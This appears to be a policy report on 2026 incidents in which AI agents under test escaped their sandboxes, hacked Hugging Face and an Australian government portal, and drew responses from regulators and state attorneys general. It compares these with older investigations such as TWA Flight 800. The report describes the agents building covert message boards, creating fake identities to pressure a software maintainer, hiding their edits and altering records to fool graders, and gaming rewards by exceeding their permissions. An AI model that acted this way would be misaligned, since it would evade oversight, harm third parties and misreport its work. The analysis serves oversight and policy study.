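| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public |
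| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |

OpenAI's email concerned a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had found and used it. Security staff handled the email like any other tip, confirming the flaw and starting to fix it. That was sensible, but it did not explain why an AI agent looking up health spending had attacked a government website. The institute best placed to investigate that did not hear about the attack until three months later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

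### Safety institutes

CAISI and UK AISI have the expertise to ask a developer why an agent behaved as it did, but they can't make the developer answer. UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot fine a company or order one to switch off a model, although Dunton (2026) calls it a "watchdog" in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

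UK AISI's main advantage is that developers let it test models with some of their safety filters turned off, so its staff can see what a model is capable of. This access depends on the developers' continued cooperation, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with them. CAISI is in much the same position, and the White House can also restrict what it publishes.

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the data came from a test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

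The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a combined 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one agent.

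In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This is a small step towards an outbreak, because the activity carried over from one run to the next.

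UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. Its explanation focuses on the test's design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But these mistakes do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

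OpenAI also stressed in its own account that the institute had enabled internet access and disabled safeguards. This is true, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because its model took part.

The account is candid, and UK AISI published it within about ten days. But the institute ran the agents, held the evidence, investigated the incident and wrote the public explanation. It decided which runs to describe and which behaviour to count as going beyond the test. It also has some interest in presenting the agents' behaviour as hard to foresee, because it advises others on how to contain agents.

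UK AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but was still working out the scope, which will matter a great deal. For their inquiry at OpenAI, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on the company's premises and looked at events from 26 June to 13 July. Both the RubyGems attack and the Australian breach happened before that period.

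### Causes that AI bodies look for

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends) as of security. A search for a culprit could easily miss an alignment failure.

An AI body would probably begin by examining how the agents were trained. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did to earn the reward. In one training run at OpenAI, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a program. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward. If an investigator finds many cases like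 this, the remedy is to change what the developer rewards, because blocking one method of cheating leaves the agents with a reason to look for another.

Investigators would also examine containment. Küsters reports that after OpenAI discovered its agents' unauthorized message board, it reset the board and fixed the flaws that had made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. Fixing the flaws was the normal response to a security problem, but it did not address the agents' tendency to work together.

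Monitoring is harder to judge, because a developer may hold clear evidence of misbehaviour without being able to find it. Some of OpenAI's agents appear to have recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. Küsters argues that spotting this afterwards in one transcript is very different from raising an alarm in time among millions. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms over ten million runs, and staff would soon stop checking every one. An AI regulator could ask how many alarms the developer received, who read them and what happened next.

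A regulator could also examine release decisions. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July and found no evidence of the agents' escape until 18 or 19 July, according to Covino and colleagues. The regulator could ask whether OpenAI had checked its recent test runs before the launch, and what it would have done if it had known about the escape.

Arnold and Llerena list many more questions, such as whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and how much effort it took to regain control. In the United States, getting answers depends mostly on what the developer is willing to disclose.

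### Remedies and weak points

The AI Office has the strongest remedies of the bodies that specialise in AI. Its fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, as Tech Policy Press notes. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, that is $1.5 billion, whereas California's law limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn does little when the company never intended to sell it, so the office would have to rely on fines and on orders to reduce the risk.

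Safety institutes can recommend better methods and adopt them in their own work. UK AISI is adding tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. If developers made the same changes, that might prevent more outbreaks than fining them would.

This approach is poorly suited to stopping an attack in progress. The agents attacked Hugging Face for about two days, while California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. The AI Office has no team that could take over a command server or clean infected machines. UK AISI could stop its own agents within an hour because it controlled the machines they ran on. No AI regulator would have that control in an outbreak on other people's computers.

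AI bodies also aren't equipped to catch criminals. If a gang stole a model and sent out agents to rob banks, the AI Office could ask the developer how the thieves got in and why the model's safeguards failed, but it could not trace the gang's payments, search their homes or arrest them. If officials first mistook the attack for an accident in a developer's test, the thieves would have more time to destroy evidence.

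These duties apply to developers, and victims have no obvious place in the system. The accounting firm from the earlier example would report its break-in to CISA or the FBI, if it reported it to anyone. The developer would have to report only after realising that the agents were its own, which could take time. OpenAI, for example, did not record the June breach in Australia until August. The developer's report might then go to Brussels. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, so American officials could in principle see both reports, but someone would still have to notice that they described the same agents.

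## What happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it could not identify the intruder. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. No federal agency is publicly known to have investigated the attack since then. State attorneys general took it up instead, mostly under consumer-protection law. The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour came from OpenAI and the outside experts it invited.

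### Warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got software packages from a shared server that could reach the internet.

Agents had been misusing the server since May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they began using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff noticed parts of the problem several times before the attack.

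| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still did not grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's internal network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
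| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server, which had crashed under their activity | Staff took the server offline, blocked the flaws they knew of and withdrew the agents' shared login |
| 7 July | No new finding | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |

On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on a new message board.

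On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single program to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by Hugging Face's account, they also got into five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use.

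OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face before. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. OpenAI acknowledges that on 26 May its agents found six users' exposed login tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. The company has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

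### From unknown attacker to failed test

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model powered the agents, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. In both cases, it assumed that an attacker had sent the agents. Hugging Face had correctly recognised the technology within days, but could not tell from this whether anyone was behind the attack.

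Safeguards on commercial models also slowed the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse its logs, but the models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on the company's own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents inside its research systems. They stopped the test and searched an outside account the agents had used for storage. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details there. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server.

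A week after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, the two companies had traced the attack by comparing records. No government agency is publicly known to have helped.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its own alerts started the investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. The difference may matter in court, because California argues that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Even in the technical report's version, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, 11 days before the alert.

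On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attack, until then attributed to an unknown party, came from one of its own tests that had gone wrong. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes the company as calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The title of OpenAI's blog post called it a "security incident during model evaluation".

OpenAI and state officials then disagreed about what kind of failure it was. In August, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Alabama's attorney general called the event an "AI lab leak". In its November complaint, California dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". In Deborah Stone's terms, Hugging Face had first described an intentional act, OpenAI described something close to an accident, and the states described carelessness.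 As Stone would expect, OpenAI preferred the explanation that assigned the least blame.

### Washington's response

The FBI was the natural agency to take the case, since Hugging Face had reported a crime and the Justice Department leads the pursuit of attackers under PPD-41. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 23 July that the FBI had declined to comment. The White House was monitoring the incident. As of early December, there is no public record of charges, or of an FBI, CISA or CAISI inquiry into the break-in.

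The FBI often doesn't comment on open investigations, so it may have done more than is publicly known. It may also have lost interest once OpenAI came forward, because hacking charges generally require that someone intended the access. But if CISA or CAISI had studied the attack, they would have had good reason to publish at least some lessons for other companies.

The main public inquiry in Washington came from Congress. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI received 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that they came from members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee.

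Hawley was mainly interested in OpenAI's leaders. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the senator called their decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human survival. A senator's letter does not oblige a company to answer, although a Senate committee can issue subpoenas. Congress can also change the law afterwards, unlike the FBI or CAISI.

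### The attorneys general

On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. They argued that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not cite a particular statute.

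The state attorneys general relied heavily on press reports about earlier warnings. In one case, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. People familiar with the company also said that OpenAI often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, covering the attack, earlier intrusions, safety procedures and concerns about testing.

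They also asked OpenAI to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it was able to do so safely. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request was narrower than press coverage suggested, because it didn't cover other tests. It also had little immediate effect on ExploitGym, which OpenAI had already blocked on 20 July. A permanent halt would have deprived OpenAI of tests that developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

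On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and announced a subpoena to compel evidence on whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a law against misleading consumers.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, most of which would suit a safety investigation just as well. The state asked which systems the agents had used, what safety measures were in place, how OpenAI discovered the attack and whether its models had broken into anything else. Only one request specifically addressed the harm to victims, and none specifically addressed what OpenAI had told its customers, though the state also asked for every document relating to the intrusion, which would include OpenAI's public statements.

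None of the requests mentions how OpenAI rewarded its models in training. Alabama might receive training records anyway, because it asked for all materials on the unreleased model behind the attack. But an investigator who suspected that training had taught the agents to cheat would probably have asked about the training directly.

Alabama also demanded the names of all employees who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. These employees could be the most useful witnesses, but OpenAI would have to list its internal critics, which could discourage staff from speaking up. The Next Web contrasts the demand with the letter three weeks earlier, in which Alabama and the other states had asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers.

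### Company law in Delaware and California

Delaware and California had another way to influence OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it had to settle with both states' attorneys general before restructuring its for-profit business. OpenAI had first proposed removing the non-profit from its oversight role. After a review lasting more than a year, Delaware did not object to the final plan and announced that it had secured structural reform and action on safety (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

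California had already obtained a binding agreement from OpenAI before the break-in. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report, says the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model. After the break-in, the state could ask whether OpenAI had kept these commitments, even though nobody had written them with an escape from a test in mind.

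Bonta's investigation became public in early September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* on 2 November that Delaware had also subpoenaed the company. Delaware is probably interested because of its role in OpenAI's restructuring, so it would ask whether the company's directors had supervised safety as they promised.

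The inquiries had support from both parties. All 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans, while Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings are Democrats.

### California's lawsuit

California sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state relies on two laws and does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

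The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, the company broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

The other claim is **public nuisance**, an old area of law that covers interference with rights a community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that other people should not have to pay to protect themselves from it.

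OpenAI could reply that it has stopped the dangerous tests and rebuilt its sandboxes, so there is no continuing nuisance for a court to end. The state answers that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged violations, pay restitution, and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer who relied on a misleading promise as a separate violation. A court order on how OpenAI runs its tests might matter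 more to a company of its size than either penalty.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it would keep working with the attorney general. The argument about other labs may not help OpenAI much, because the attack is harder to call unforeseeable if every major lab knew that agents might misbehave this way.

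No court had ruled on the claims by early December, and Alabama, Delaware and Hawley do not appear to have published findings. The table compares the American responses.

| Body | Name for the event | Law or authority | Cause it focused on | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | No distinct name in public | Monitoring, with no formal inquiry announced | None in public | None in public |
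| FBI, CISA and CAISI | None in public | No public inquiry | None in public | None in public |
| 15 attorneys general, 3 August | A "hacking intrusion" by a model OpenAI "unleashed" | Consumer-protection and data-privacy law | Poor control and oversight of tests | Preservation of records, a halt to some hacking tests and protection for whistleblowers |
| Alabama, 24 August | "AI lab leak" | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Missing safeguards and earlier warnings | Documents and names |
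| Senator Hawley, 9 September | A breach, in press reports | Congressional oversight | "Reckless" decisions by OpenAI's leaders | Answers to 16 questions |
| Delaware, reported 2 November | A hack, in press reports | Probably its authority over companies and non-profits | Probably whether OpenAI kept its safety commitments | Evidence under subpoena |
| California, 16 November | A "cyberattack" that was "entirely foreseeable" | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Known risks, weak monitoring and a culture that put growth first | Court orders, penalties, restitution and profits |

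### Why the states could act

Consumer-protection law suited the subject poorly but gave the states useful powers. It covers almost anything a business does in public, and it let Alabama demand records without first showing that anyone had committed a crime. No specialised American body had both the technical knowledge to investigate the break-in and the power to make OpenAI cooperate. State prosecutors also had recent experience with the company, as Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing it over harm to users of its chatbot.

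The states came in soon after OpenAI's announcement turned an attack by an unknown party into a failure at a known company. That timing fits the idea that what people call an event matters, but the announcement also gave the states a company they could subpoena. The attorneys general would have had little to do if the attacker had remained unknown, whatever anyone called the event.

Their questions also went well beyond the usual subjects of consumer law, and Alabama asked for much of what an AI regulator would have wanted. Having a consumer-protection office in charge therefore did not prevent a wider inquiry, but it probably did affect the explanation California emphasised. To win, California must show that the company broke its promises, so its complaint concentrates on warnings, decisions and corporate culture. The investigators OpenAI invited in had less reason to look for someone to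 blame.

### What the invited investigators found

Three outside organisations helped OpenAI investigate. CrowdStrike, a security company, examined the intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research studied why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI combined their input with its own work in the August technical report. METR and Redwood also wrote up their findings independently.

OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response and hired experts, including CrowdStrike. Companies often have lawyers hire forensic investigators, partly because this can help keep the results confidential if someone sues. According to OpenAI, CrowdStrike's job was to validate key findings and help identify improvements. OpenAI presents the conclusions as its own, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of them CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any.

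The security failure happened largely because the controls depended on one another. The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but agents could get around this by taking over the package server. Many agents also used the same login, so they could all write to the same places. OpenAI concluded that it needed several independent controls.

If an agent has a one in 100 chance of beating each of three controls, and the controls are independent, its chance of beating all three is one in a million. But if all three rely on the same server, an agent that takes over the server may beat them together. Agents that share discoveries make the problem worse, because once one finds a way through, the rest can copy it.

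**The alignment failure** started with tasks that the agents may not have been able to solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI gave them longer to work on a problem.

An honest agent might have reported that it was stuck, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be very persistent, and training had sometimes rewarded it for going beyond what it was allowed to do. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

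The message board also stemmed partly from training. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks the first board existed. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. This helps explain why agents built a new board in July after OpenAI closed the old one.

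METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that those agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Most other accounts don't say that the agents wanted to know how the grader worked. Hugging Face thought they wanted answers to the test, the 15 attorneys general wrote of a stolen answer key, and OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions online. An agent might want both, but the fixes differ. If the agents wanted answers, a developer could hide the answers better and remove impossible tasks. If they wanted to know how the grader worked, the same behaviour could appear in any test with a grader, and the developer would need to change what training teaches models to care about.

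One of OpenAI's findings supports METR's view. Some agents tried to alter or erase records of their work to hide their cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers, and found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

OpenAI also tested whether its usual safeguards would have helped. In early experiments, the agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are more reassuring about the products than about research, where developers remove such protections to see what a model can do.

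### The limits of an invited inquiry

METR and Redwood's outside review of the agents' behaviour covered only 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI's account begins on 8 May, and much of the behaviour developed during training. The reviewers could count the agents on the message board in July, but their review did not cover the board's first appearance or the weeks in which OpenAI failed to notice it.

The period also ended too soon. On 19 July, agents using another internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. The new agents used these to regain administrator access, then took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This may be the most important episode of the month for anyone worried about an outbreak, because one group of agents had left tools that another could use after the first had stopped running.

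Arnold and Llerena object that the review also depended on OpenAI's consent. METR could publish its own conclusions, but it could not extend the inquiry to the other losses of control that OpenAI later acknowledged to California. OpenAI may have had good reasons to limit the review, such as protecting its security and getting results quickly, but outsiders cannot check this without an investigator who can insist on a broader review.

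So far, though, compulsory powers have produced less public information than cooperation did. METR got to read the agents' transcripts, while California complains that its subpoenas brought mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A company has reason to be more open with researchers who can help it fix a problem than with a prosecutor who might sue.

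The lawsuit could make other developers more cautious about voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published the dates of the warnings in May, June and July, and conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response. California can now use this timeline to argue that the attack was foreseeable. After seeing that, another developer might invite fewer outsiders or publish a shorter report.

If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, California could ask the court to order the company to make employees testify under oath and to hand over records, including training data, internal messages and details of every time OpenAI lost control of its agents. The two sides might settle first, which could keep much of that evidence from the public.

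## Does the agency in charge change the causes found? Evidence from closed cases

The July 2026 break-in is too recent to show whether the choice of agency affects which causes investigators find and what anyone does about them. Older cases are more useful because the investigations are finished and the remedies are known. In three of them, one group looked for a culprit while another looked for what had failed: the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the anthrax letters of 2001, and the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023.

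### Two inquiries into one explosion

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island about 12 minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates civil aircraft accidents and recommends safety changes, began its usual inquiry. The FBI opened a parallel criminal investigation.

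The FBI had good reasons to suspect an attack. The crew had sent no distress call, and witnesses described flare-like objects in the sky. Missile experts from the Defense Intelligence Agency thought many of these accounts were consistent with a shoulder-launched missile. Ramzi Yousef was on trial in New York for plotting to blow up 12 American airliners. Anyone who had fired a missile was still free, close to one of the country's busiest airports.

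In August the FBI's laboratory found traces of explosives in the wreckage, but no blast damage. In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, announced that a bomb-sniffing dog had trained on the same aircraft in June, which explained the traces.

The FBI controlled much of the evidence. The NTSB normally interviews witnesses with the help of the airline, the manufacturer and other parties, but it did not do so in this case because federal criminal investigators wanted the accounts kept confidential. According to the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), an NTSB investigator read the FBI's interview notes and briefed colleagues on them. From November 1996, the NTSB could see documents with the names blacked out. It planned to discuss the witnesses at a public hearing in December 1997, but dropped the subject when the FBI objected.

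The NTSB did not learn who the witnesses were until about 21 months after the crash, and it chose not to interview most of them again. It relied instead on 736 accounts written by FBI agents, generally in the agents' own words. The agents had not asked the witnesses to check the accounts. Of these witnesses, 258 had seen a streak of light, and the NTSB concluded that most of the 258 had seen burning fuel from the aircraft as it broke up, not a missile.

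NTSB staff also complained about how the FBI handled the wreckage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000) records their testimony at a hearing in May 1999. Michael Marx, who had run the NTSB's materials laboratory, said the FBI insisted on taking and developing all photographs, and that some he had asked for never arrived. Henry Hughes, another investigator, saw an FBI agent trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer. Marx thought the wreckage recovered by the autumn of 1996 made it unreasonable to keep pushing the bomb and missile theories.

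Lewis Schiliro, head of the FBI's New York office, replied that the government had no data on what a missile does to a large airliner, so the FBI needed more tests before it could rule out a missile. After 16 months and more than 7,000 interviews, the FBI found no evidence of a crime.

The hearing is one-sided in some respects. Its chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, called the FBI's leadership a "disaster" before any witness had spoken. But the NTSB's own report confirms the restrictions on witness interviews, which limited the safety inquiry more than an agent's use of a hammer did.

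### The report that did not arrive

Fire investigators at another law enforcement agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), concluded in January 1997 that a mechanical failure of the centre wing fuel tank had probably caused the explosion. The FBI closed its case much later.

GAO's *FBI* (1999), a briefing by Congress's investigative office, describes what happened to ATF's report. In March 1997 James Kallstrom, who led the FBI's investigation, first refused to accept the report, then took it but told ATF not to give it to the NTSB. A senior Treasury official, an old friend of Kallstrom's, ordered ATF to deliver it only to the FBI.

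The NTSB had no record of receiving the report from the FBI. It got an unofficial copy but felt unable to cite it in public, so it could not use the report to press the FAA for faster action on fuel tanks. FBI officials believed they had sent the report and produced an unsigned covering letter, but admitted that the report might have been lost on the way.

Grassley suspected that the report was withheld for legal reasons. Prosecutors have to disclose evidence that could help a defendant, so anyone tried for bombing the aircraft could have used a government report blaming the fuel tank in their defense. If he was right, a safety warning was kept from the agency best placed to use it because of a possible trial, even though there was no defendant.

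The practical harm may have been smaller than this suggests. Andrew Vita, the ATF official who had pushed for the report's release, testified that the NTSB's investigators already knew its substance. When asked whether the FBI's approach had delayed the discovery of the cause, Vita said it would be unfair to say it had without knowing what other information the FBI had.

The FBI also had a reasonable objection to sharing everything, because the NTSB lets companies take part in investigations that may end up blaming them. The NTSB itself had trouble getting evidence from the manufacturer. Boeing had studied the heating of centre fuel tanks in 1980, but GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999) notes that the NTSB did not receive the study until June 1999.

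### Who has priority when a crash may be a crime

A federal law, 49 U.S.C. § 1131, gives the NTSB's investigation of an aircraft accident priority over any other federal agency's. Other agencies can take part, but not in deciding the probable cause. Under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the NTSB also has the first right of access to wreckage.

Since November 2000, the law has required the NTSB to give up its priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The NTSB can still continue its own investigation, and the agencies must exchange appropriate information promptly.

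The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress added this exception four years after the crash. In 1996 the law gave the NTSB priority, but the FBI took charge anyway. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, told GAO that this was partly because Kallstrom had a strong personality and the NTSB officials at the scene had weak ones. The FBI also had far more people there. So neither the name of the event nor the agencies' legal powers fully explain who led.

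The exception would probably have given the FBI the lead in July 1996 as well, since the evidence at the time easily met its low standard. The law does not set out how the NTSB regains priority when suspicion of a crime fades. A similar rule for AI incidents would put the FBI in charge of almost every outbreak at first.

### Twelve years to a fuel tank rule

In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that a flammable mixture of fuel and air had exploded in the centre wing tank. It could not be certain what had ignited the mixture, but the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

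The aircraft's wiring was in typical condition for its age, and its maintenance met industry standards. The underlying problem was the design philosophy of manufacturers and the FAA, who accepted that fuel tanks would contain flammable vapour and relied on preventing sparks. The NTSB thought no tank's safety should depend on keeping every spark out.

On 13 December 1996, five months after the crash of TWA Flight 800 and before the FBI had finished its investigation, the NTSB asked the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive mixtures in their fuel tanks. It suggested loading cooler fuel before take-off in the meantime and filling the empty space in the tanks with nitrogen in the longer term. The FAA replied that controlling the vapour would be a major task with significant economic implications. In 1998 an expert group concluded that changing existing aircraft was not yet feasible.

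The first general rule, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (May 2001), required manufacturers to show that their designs kept ignition sources out of fuel tanks. Reports kept coming in of possible sources that the manufacturers' reviews had missed, including a loose screw that could fall into a pump's electrical windings.

In 2005 the FAA proposed to tackle the vapour itself, but the industry objected to the cost, according to 6abc's *US unveils new rule on airplane fuel tanks*. The final rule, the FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), came 12 years after the crash and covered about 2,700 existing airliners and 2,300 new ones. Airlines had nine more years to finish refitting the existing aircraft, according to Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions*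 (2008).

The FBI's inquiry was active for 16 of those 144 months, and the NTSB issued its main recommendations while it was under way. Cost and technology explain much more of the delay. The FAA tested nitrogen systems as early as 1969 but judged them too expensive. It adopted the 2008 rule after engineers developed a much cheaper version.

An older case better shows why it helps to look beyond the culprit. In 1989 a bomb exploded aboard Avianca Flight 203 over Colombia, and a US jury later convicted a member of the Medellín drug cartel. The FAA cites an NTSB finding that the bomb punctured the centre fuel tank and ignited the vapour inside, causing a second explosion that destroyed the aircraft, although the bomb itself had not compromised the aircraft's structure. The FAA believes a system for reducing the danger from fuel vapour would have prevented the second explosion. The criminal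 explanation was correct, but other airliners still had the same weakness seven years later.

### A Chinese group and a careless company

In June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed strange activity in the department's email, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. Hackers had obtained one of the secret keys that Microsoft used to sign digital passes to its customers' accounts. With the key, they could forge passes and read mail without a password. They got into the accounts of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

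In July, Microsoft attributed the theft to Storm-0558, its name for a spying group based in China. The attribution did not explain why a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts could open government mailboxes seven years later.

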